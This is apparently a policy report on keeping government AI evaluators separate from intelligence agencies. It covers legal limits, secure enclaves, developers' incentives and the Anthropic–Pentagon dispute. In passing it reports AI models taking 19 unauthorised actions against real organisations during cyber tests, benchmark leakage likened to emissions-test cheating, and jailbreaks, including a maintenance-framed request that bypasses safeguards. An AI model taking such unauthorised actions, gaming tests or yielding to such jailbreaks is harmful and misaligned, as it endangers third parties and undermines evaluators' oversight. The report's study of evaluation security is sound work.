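No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the fullest form of managed access remains largely untested. The OPCW's files are also a target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network from a nearby car park. Such an attack can't reach information that inspectors leave at the plant.

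An AI test is harder to limit in this way. An inspector often needs only a yes or no about one chemical, but testers who want to know how well a model can hack need to watch it work. They could still keep the prompts and logs on the developer's computers and take away only scores and short descriptions. A government that receives only a score must trust the people who calculated it, and will find it harder to check whether problems have been fixed.

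### What researchers have proposed for AI

Most published proposals are about the boundary between a developer and its evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access their role requires and recording which files they open. Hurel and colleagues add data minimisation, which means collecting only the data needed for the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", and they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

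These measures would help a government evaluator too, but they don't explain how to separate it from its own country's intelligence agencies. Detailed proposals for doing this seem scarce. The closest are clauses in bills, such as the FRONTIER Act's rule that only staff with a "need to know" may read developers' reports.

### A limit in law and a separate host

A short statute could follow the census model. It would allow CAISI, and anyone who receives a developer's information or access from CAISI, to use them only to assess and reduce the risks of the AI model under test. It should cover access as well as information, because otherwise an NSA officer could borrow a tester's account without violating the statute. It would restrict an agency that wanted to keep software flaws, run the AI model, exploit its weaknesses, or study the company and its logs. It would also end the circularity between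 the Trade Secrets Act and Executive Order 12333. In Britain, a similar statute would have to override section 19 of the 2008 Act.

The limit would stop officials from using test reports for some legitimate purposes, such as deciding on export controls or tracing a foreign spy. Lawyers might argue that breaking into a hostile group's computers "reduces the risks" of a model the group uses, so the law should exclude intelligence collection by name. Congress could still repeal the limit with a single clause in an emergency bill, as it did for education records in 2001. The limit would not affect CAISI's studies of Chinese models whose weights are public, since no developer provides access for those studies.

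Housing the evaluator in a separate agency makes it harder for intelligence staff to use the model or read the files informally. Congress could assign the testing of covered models to CAISI and let the NSA receive only the score it needs to designate them. CAISI would then need more cleared staff and classified computers than its small budget can easily cover, and the government would pay for some skills twice. A government can also undo the separation by reorganising. Britain announced UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office without passing a law. A statute could fix the evaluator's place and reporting line, but the president would still direct both agencies.

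### Staff, computers and keys

Specialists on loan from an intelligence agency could help write tests before a model arrives, then leave before the testing starts. This would apply UNMOVIC's one-way flow to people. The evaluator's own staff would have to wait perhaps two years before joining an agency, by which time much of what they knew about unreleased models would be out of date. Together, these rules would reduce leaks of information that people carry in their memory.

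Waiting periods would also make recruitment harder. Even without one, the Huawei centre fell to 34 staff at one point in 2019, though it had budgeted for 40. Under a two-year rule, Adam Beaumont could not have gone straight back to GCHQ, and he might not have agreed to run UK AISI. Managers could weaken the rule by granting waivers, and nobody can easily stop a former tester from giving informal advice.

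The evaluator should also run its own computers and hold its own encryption keys. If the NSA stored CAISI's classified data without the keys, it could not secretly copy the logs and read them. Accounts that expire after each test would stop an agency from using the evaluator's access to keep using the model. CAISI would have to pay for a separate secure network, and sharing an urgent finding would take longer. Shared system administrators are a weak point because they may be able to reach the data before it is encrypted. A superior could also order CAISI to hand over the keys.

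### A disclosure log, notice and an outside audit

A log of onward disclosures would record what information left the evaluator, who received it, for what purpose and under what legal authority. It would also name anyone the recipient passed it to. In the hypothetical case of the 40 software flaws, an inspector could use the log to find out which agencies knew about each flaw before the software's maker did. The log would not prevent such transfers. Keeping it would take little staff time, but it would need protection because a foreign spy could learn from it what interests American agencies. An official could avoid the log by giving an oral briefing, or by claiming that sharing within the government is not "disclosure". The law should therefore define disclosure to include both practices.

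The OPCW's 30-day notice could be adapted so that a developer learns of a proposed transfer in time to object or go to court. Notice would be most useful for transfers of internal documents and details of safeguards, where the developer knows best what harm could follow. Agencies would object that notice reveals what they are interested in, and they would probably ask for the right to delay it. To prevent indefinite delay, a law could set a limit of 60 days and require a judge to approve any extension.

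An outside auditor could check all of these rules, but only with a wider remit than Ernst & Young had. The auditor would have to examine whether the evaluator is independent of intelligence agencies, including entry to buildings, access to computers and staff on loan. The agencies should have no part in choosing the auditor, unlike in the Huawei audit, where GCHQ invited the firms that competed. The statute must also expressly give the auditor access to protected information, because under the 1988 opinion a strict secrecy rule kept trade secrets from Congress's own auditor.

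Auditors with the right clearances are scarce, and each one is another person who knows the secrets. A government could also weaken the audit by narrowing its scope. The Huawei board at least published what its audit excluded.

### An exception for emergencies

Suppose testers find that a model can shut down a power grid through a flaw that criminals have already begun to use. They should not have to wait for the developer's objections before warning the grid's defenders. A narrow exception could permit an immediate warning when there is a specific and imminent threat to life or essential services. The recipients could use the information only for defence, and the evaluator would record the disclosure and notify the developer within days.

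Without this exception, officials could have to choose between obeying the rules and preventing a disaster, and there would soon be pressure to repeal the whole law. But the exception doesn't close any route of leakage, and it is the easiest measure to abuse. The 1942 act required only that an agency want census records for "the conduct of the war", which was broad enough to cover the Secret Service's request for the names of people of one ancestry in one city. Each use of an AI exception should therefore expire within a fixed time unless someone outside the evaluator and the intelligence agencies renews it. If the government also had to publish the number of uses each year, Congress could see whether use of the emergency exception had become routine.

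## Can technology limit what an evaluator is able to take?

Technical controls can stop testers from copying a model's weights and can record every query they send, but they can't control what testers later do with what they find or remember. The most advanced of these controls, the secure enclave, can hide a government's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the government. Two trials have demonstrated this with small models and fixed sets of questions. But hiding the questions also hides misuse, unless both sides agree beforehand on what the testers may run.

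### Testing on the developer's computers

In most outside tests, the model runs on the developer's servers and testers query it through an interface the developer controls, so they never hold the weights. The developer can choose which version of the model the testers use, limit the number of queries and close the account when the test ends.

Testers could still collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. Hurel and colleagues rate this a medium risk and suggest that contracts forbid testers from logging answers for that purpose.

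Testers who need to see the model's internals can work on the developer's premises under supervision, or remotely on a machine that stops them from exporting files. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) review published proposals of this kind and point out that the weights can stay on the developer's servers under all of them.

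Logs can show how testers use their access, but to reveal misuse they would have to link each query and answer to a named tester, a model version and a time. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing the sessions for unusual patterns of queries. A log can't block a bad query, but testers who expect someone to read the log will be more careful. Press accounts of the August 2026 framework don't mention logging.

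It also matters who keeps the log. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control on their list to the developer, which is realistic only if the developer runs the computers. In a classified government facility, the developer would have to rely on the government's records.

Government evaluators may object to logs that the developer can read, because the evaluators' queries can be sensitive too. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no record of queries. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get the same promise, or whether anyone could check that a developer kept it. Without a record, the developer would also lose its evidence of misuse.

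### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read what is in its memory, and can claim to have run one program while running another. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
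2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints, a step called remote attestation.
4. Before sending any data, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public, anyone can build the software and work out the right fingerprints.
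5. Both sides send in their data over encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only after both have approved it, then gives the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Two millionaires could use the same method to find out who is richer without telling each other their bank balances. They would approve a program that compares the balances, reports which is larger and then deletes everything.

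An AI test is harder because the code may contain trade secrets too. Each side can hide parts of its code if the system checks that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

With an enclave, the two sides don't have to trust each other with their secrets, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the company running the computer not to conspire against them. This may be enough protection between two companies, but it is weaker against an intelligence agency, which might be able to compel, persuade or hack both the manufacturer and the operator. Outsiders also can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software, although Trask and colleagues note that it is the same for every user, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one victim.

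Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two memory addresses point to the same location in memory. There is no public evidence that an agency has used such an attack on an AI evaluation.

### The 2024 biology test

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. UK AISI supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied a model. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), a researcher first wrote the test code using a dummy model and invented questions. Both organisations then read and signed the code, and could check a shared log of everything done in the project.

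The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection. The enclave sent the result to the researcher and shut down. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that it produced certificates proving that it had run only the approved code.

The setup hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from UK AISI, but both were already public. The model was GPT-2, an old model used in place of one of Anthropic's own, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset. Anthropic could read the test code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

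The trial was therefore mainly a test of the approval procedure. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems were solved and that only engineering remained before the largest models could be tested this way. Trask and colleagues were more cautious. They still had to find a way to hide the architecture, and they warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model.

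### The Gemini trial

The second trial protected real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* describes the design. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not release.

The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

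Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on a single H100 in its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

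The paper reports no scores, so it shows that the method ran but not how well the model performed. The encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

They also acknowledge gaps in the protection. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because running Gemini without Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report that helped to prove Google could not read the prompts. A government with classified questions would probably want someone other than Google to do the checking.

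The largest models need many connected chips, a setup the paper leaves for future work. The trial therefore doesn't show that an enclave could hold a model like Mythos, whose hacking ability interests the NSA.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined to study how to test AI while keeping the models, data or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as a reason for confidentiality, along with intellectual property and data protection. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, the OpenMined software used in both trials, and the results will inform voluntary standards.

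NIST's examples of what the research might help measure are effects on the workforce and productivity. It did not say that CAISI would use enclaves to test unreleased models. The agreement also doesn't protect AI developers directly, because the law on such agreements protects confidential information supplied by the organisation that signs, here OpenMined. A developer would need its own agreement.

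Enclaves could still help with CAISI's most sensitive tests. If CAISI could use them to hide its questions from a developer, it would have less need to move the model into a classified facility, where the developer can't see what happens to it.

### Secret tests and proof of proper use

Evaluators want to hide their prompts partly because a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it, even by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals*, found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models they examined. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions cheating, in which the cars' software recognised an official test and changed how the engine ran.

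Developers want to know that testers are staying within the agreed purpose, preferably while the test is still running. Bucknall and colleagues describe two sets of information: what the evaluator wants to keep private and what the developer needs to know. A conflict arises when the two overlap. In a government hacking test, the prompts are in both sets, because they contain the state's secrets and are the best evidence of what the testers are doing.

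Suppose an NSA specialist on loan to CAISI is testing a model in an enclave. The approved program passes prompts to the model and returns the answers. The specialist replaces a description of a practice network with a description of a foreign ministry's real one. The developer receives a valid report that the approved program ran on the approved model. The developer can't tell that anything is wrong, because the program works the same way on both prompts.

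The two sides could agree on the queries beforehand. CAISI could fix its list of prompts and give the developer a hash of the list, so the developer could detect any later change. But the hash would not show whether the original prompts were proper, so someone the developer trusts would have to read them. This also works only for a fixed list, and in a realistic hacking test, testers choose each query after reading the last answer.

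Another option is to limit what leaves the enclave. If only test scores left, a spy looking for a way into a network would gain little. But in the Gemini trial, AVERI's staff read the model's full answers, so an enclave on the same terms would give a dishonest tester everything the model wrote. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, describes a stricter design by the think tank Pour Demain, in which testers could record and adjust some of a model's internal states, but the system would restrict and monitor the data they exported.

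A neutral intermediary could also watch the whole test and tell the developer only whether the testers kept to the agreed purpose. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control. Another problem for a government test is finding an intermediary whom the developer trusts and the intelligence agencies will clear. An outside auditor who checks the organisational rules might also be able to watch the test.

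The simplest answer would be to let the developer approve everything. OpenMined's earlier projects worked this way. Beers and Toner see it as a weakness because a company can refuse an important question, but the same veto protects a developer worried about espionage. A test can also improve when the evaluator is open with the developer. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could have helped an outside evaluator find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's methods.

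Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give much of that help by telling evaluators more about the model, which preserves the evaluators' independence. They also suggest making tests more secret when their subjects are more sensitive. CAISI could let developers read most of its prompts and hide only those that draw on classified knowledge. The intermediary would then have far fewer prompts to check, and a dishonest tester would have fewer hidden prompts among which to conceal an improper one.

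### Findings and memory

An enclave can stop testers from taking the weights, but a useful test has to release some findings. In the hypothetical case of the 40 software flaws, releasing only the number 40 would reveal almost nothing, and nobody could fix the flaws. Releasing full descriptions would let the software's makers write patches, but an intelligence agency could use the same descriptions to exploit the flaws before they were patched. Encryption can limit who reads the findings, but it can't stop an authorized reader from using them for another purpose.

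Hurel and colleagues rate the accidental exposure of evaluation results as a high risk. They recommend rules on how long testers may keep transcripts, and contracts that require them to destroy data. These measures cover files but not what testers remember. A tester who learns that a model drops its safeguards when a request looks like routine maintenance can repeat the trick months later without notes. Waiting periods and legal limits on use address that problem better than software does, though an evaluator can also divide the work so that few people see every successful attack.

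## What do developers do when they distrust the evaluator?

Large AI developers kept submitting models to government testers in 2026, and there is no public evidence that any refused because it feared intelligence collection. Anthropic continued while it was suing the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. But participation is weak evidence of trust, because refusing can harm a developer, and a developer with doubts can share less with the testers without explaining why.

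### When a test is worth the risk

When testing is voluntary, a developer can weigh the benefits of a test against the risk that an intelligence agency will divert the developer's information to its own use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing is worth 10 to the developer because it finds faults and reassures customers, and that the developer would lose 200 if its information were diverted. If the chance of diversion is *p*, the developer's expected gain is 10 − 200*p*, so a developer that considered only these factors would refuse testing if *p* were above 5%.

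A developer's decision to participate depends on its own estimate of *p*. An honest evaluator can lose participants if its rules are secret, because a developer that can't read them has to guess.

A developer can also delay the test, hand over a weaker or later version, demand stricter terms, or hire a private evaluator. Suppose submitting a version with the safeguards left on makes the test worth only 6 to the developer but cuts the possible loss to 40. The developer then expects to gain 6 − 40*p*. It does best by submitting the full version when *p* is below 2.5%, the weaker version when *p* is between 2.5% and 15%, and nothing when *p* is above 15%. The government therefore gets a poor test over most of the range in which it gets one at all, and officials who only counted participating companies would not notice.

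Stricter terms can make a developer willing to submit the full version of its model by lowering *p*, the developer's estimate of the chance of diversion. For example, a developer that would withhold the full version at 8% would submit it if keeping the model on its own servers lowered *p* to 2%.

Developers may withhold cooperation for reasons unrelated to spying. A company that fears intelligence collection would want to know which offices can reach its model and to read the logs. One that fears regulation would want a promise that officials won't use the results to restrict its products. One worried about rivals would want those rivals to face the same tests.

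A developer might also just fear an accident. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cyber tests. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key classifiers. Private evaluators make mistakes too. A misconfiguration by the testing firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and break into another company's systems.

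### What developers wanted from the federal process

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies at the White House meeting on 4 August 2026 agreed to the voluntary framework, according to Nolan. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the administration's plan could be an important step. He wanted defined criteria and timelines, and a process that let companies release models "safely and quickly", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). These requests reflect OpenAI's concern about delay.

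The developers' edits to the draft are not public. In the only reported request, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for it to cover open-weight models too, which would have put the same burden on competitors that let anyone download their models. The companies may also have asked for limits on what the NSA could do with a model, but there is no public report of this.

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, instead of early checkpoints. A distrustful developer would prefer this rule because a later version reveals less about the company's plans. But the rule may also exist because a finished model better represents what the public will get. It is not known who proposed the rule. Nolan adds that the secure environments holding the models will log access in detail, but does not say who keeps the logs or whether developers can read them.

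Smaller laboratories, by contrast, worried about being left out, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model at all.

A developer that fully trusts the NSA could still worry about the voluntary process. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that companies that stay out may face informal pressure, especially once their competitors join. It also warns clients about risks to their intellectual property during the 30-day window, and that litigants might later subpoena data on flaws shared with the clearinghouse.

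In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety, with a mandatory evaluation before each release. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks.

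OpenAI's proposal lists access to classified intelligence among the government's unique strengths. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to keep the intelligence agencies away from CAISI, though the proposal could easily be read as favoring a civilian evaluator over the NSA. Fear of regulation explains the limits on CAISI's power better than fear of spying does. Eight days later, Anthropic went further, proposing that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Both companies were asking for more government testing than the law required.

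### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has publicly resisted some intelligence uses of its models, but it did so as a supplier to the government. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later disagreed over terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

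On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

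Anthropic won in California. On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful and that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements on AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this concern reasonable. It held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice, according to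 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. So other developers that insist on limits in a contract may now face exclusion even if they keep quiet about them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert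 Smith Freehills Kramer considers such petitions generally unlikely to succeed but gives this one better odds than usual.

For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from defence work, but the California injunction still blocks the designation under section 3252. Contractors need not act until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

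The dispute shows that refusing the government can hurt a company. Anthropic told the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The dispute was about a customer's use of a product, however, so it does not show that Anthropic distrusted an evaluator.

A developer is more likely to take part in a safety test if refusing would hurt its business. Suppose a developer that declined would lose 30 in government business and goodwill, and that officials would not accept a weaker version of its model. It would now take part as long as 10 − 200*p* was greater than −30, which means as long as the chance of diversion was below 20%. A company could then submit its full model while believing there was nearly a one-in-five chance of misuse. There is no public evidence that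 officials have threatened a developer for declining a safety test, but after this case a developer might agree to one without being threatened.

### The June 2026 restrictions

Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is the public version, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos is the more capable system it is built on. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so developers had reason to ask whether results from a safety test had led to the ban.

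Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive's trigger as a jailbreak that essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

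The finding came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also builds its own models. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reports that, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to senior officials that week. It is less clear why Amazon had been testing the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that one source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, officials were involved in the test, but it was still not a CAISI evaluation.

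*Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*, an anonymous news digest from The Executive Brief, relays another Politico report that the discovery reached the White House and the NSA. If that is right, an intelligence agency learned about a weak safeguard without an evaluator's help, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by turning CAISI away.

CAISI's own results apparently favoured Anthropic. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic later added a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI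 has not published its own account of this finding.

An anonymous senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the export controls and damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, but a person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had received 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this with the company.

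Anthropic objected to the lack of written evidence and of a process set out in law, but did not accuse anyone of spying. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Commerce Department lifted the last controls on 30 June, after the company made commitments that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. It also reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

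The Fable case weakens the incentive to take part in testing, even though no test caused the ban. A developer submits a model partly in the hope that a good result will protect it from sudden intervention, but weeks of favourable tests did not protect Fable. If this lowered the value of testing from 10 to 4 in the first example, the developer would stop taking part at a 2% chance of diversion instead of 5%.

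### Selling to intelligence agencies while submitting to tests

Most of the large developers do business with the national security agencies, so presumably they don't simply distrust intelligence agencies. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. All four have agreements with CAISI, as does Microsoft, which put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies in 2024.

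Anthropic did both throughout its dispute with the Pentagon. The government kept using ClaudeGov, Anthropic's version of Claude for government customers, after calling the company a risk. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had access to Mythos 5 until the June restrictions.

Anthropic has also given evaluators material that an intelligence agency could exploit. It let CAISI and UK AISI test several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government testers found a range of vulnerabilities, and the company says their findings helped it strengthen its defences. It has since given both bodies access to newer versions. If Anthropic had believed the testers were passing its weaknesses to the NSA or GCHQ, it would probably have stopped giving them access, unless it thought that refusing would harm it more.

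A developer that sells to an agency does not consent to everything the agency might do, and an agency that borrowed an evaluator's access would bypass the terms of the sale. Still, if an agency such as the NSA can already buy a model, it gains less by misusing a test of that model, and the developer has less to lose. This does not apply to things that are not for sale, such as internal documents or a version without safeguards.

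### Foreign developers and customers

A foreign developer may have much more to lose. Ropes & Gray warns that if companies outside the United States have to submit models to an American signals intelligence agency, the American and foreign AI industries could become more separate. A French company, for instance, might lose contracts with its own government even if the NSA never misused the model. It could use a European evaluator instead. No foreign developer is publicly known to have declined the American process for this reason.

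American developers also have to think about foreign customers. The closest precedent is the reaction to Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, which included PRISM, an NSA programme that obtained data from American internet companies. The best-known figures for lost business are forecasts. That August, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He took forecasts of the market's size and assumed that the companies would lose 10% of their foreign business at the low end and 20% at the high end. He drew on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one.

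James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the damage could reach $180 billion by 2016. His figure was much higher because he also counted losses from American customers who might avoid cloud services, and losses by providers in other countries whose governments spied too. Neither forecast measures sales that companies lost.

Some companies did lose business after the disclosures about NSA surveillance. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing the disclosures. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reported in November 2013 that orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Its executives said the disclosures had made some Chinese customers hesitate. But Cisco's sales were weak across emerging markets, so the disclosures caused only part of the fall, and how much is unknown.

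The cloud industry as a whole kept growing. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016, so demand did not collapse, though Amazon might have grown even faster without the disclosures. The precedent therefore supports the claim that American companies lost business from governments and other sensitive customers more than the claim that customers in general abandoned American technology. The size of that loss is uncertain.

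Comparable figures for AI purchases in 2026 are scarce, and the June restrictions would make them hard to interpret. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, so those who now prefer a French or Chinese model may fear another interruption more than the NSA. Customers also have reasons to worry about the data developers keep. Anthropic requires that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It did not say how many of those customers were foreign, or whether any had mentioned government access.

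## Should intelligence agencies run the evaluations, share in them or stay out?

The debate is mostly over who should run the tests of advanced AI models, and hardly anyone in it wants to keep intelligence agencies away from the models altogether. The June 2026 order made the NSA's director responsible for designating models but did not settle who should run the tests. The agencies have a strong claim to advise on tests and to use the models themselves. Their claim to run the tests is weaker because civilian staff with security clearances could do most of the same work, though CAISI would need far more money and people.

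### The case for intelligence leadership

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May 2026 that spy agencies should have early access to AI models. He called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. An agency that protects military networks needs to know what a model can do before a foreign rival has a similar one, and a test before release may be its first chance to find out.

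National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, must evaluate models capable of offensive hacking, The Next Web reports. The National Cyber Director's office proposed putting a large evaluation centre under the intelligence director. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which quotes The Washington Post at length, suggests that intelligence agencies might examine a new model's risks more closely than the Commerce Department would, because the department promotes the American AI industry.

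Himes's argument is a stronger case for giving intelligence agencies access to models than for giving them control of evaluations, because the NSA can buy a model while someone else tests it. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role and warned that a long feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic would be a "massive liability" for national security.

### The case for civilian leadership

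Nolan reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Car safety is a useful comparison. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Buyers can then compare cars, and other engineers can dispute the results.

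Trust is another reason not to have intelligence agencies run the evaluations. Senator Ted Budd wrote in a letter that NIST's experts had become "a trusted resource" for leading developers. Commerce officials argued that companies would stop volunteering their models to a centre run by the intelligence community, and thought other countries would see its safety tests as weaponised. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) likewise predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

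The evidence so far only partly supports these predictions. The large American developers kept submitting models after the NSA gained its new role, but that may reflect pressure more than trust. Foreign governments' reactions are still mostly unknown.

### Dividing the work

Civilian and intelligence bodies could also divide the work between them. Budd's letter asks the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together. IAPS's *After Mythos* suggests that the NSA's AI Security Center help developers detect threats to the data centres that hold their models' weights. This would use the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers without giving it the results of safety tests.

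The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes instead that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to assess the models. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Cleared federal agencies would then make the final decision. The government already uses a similar procedure, FedRAMP, to approve cloud computing services.

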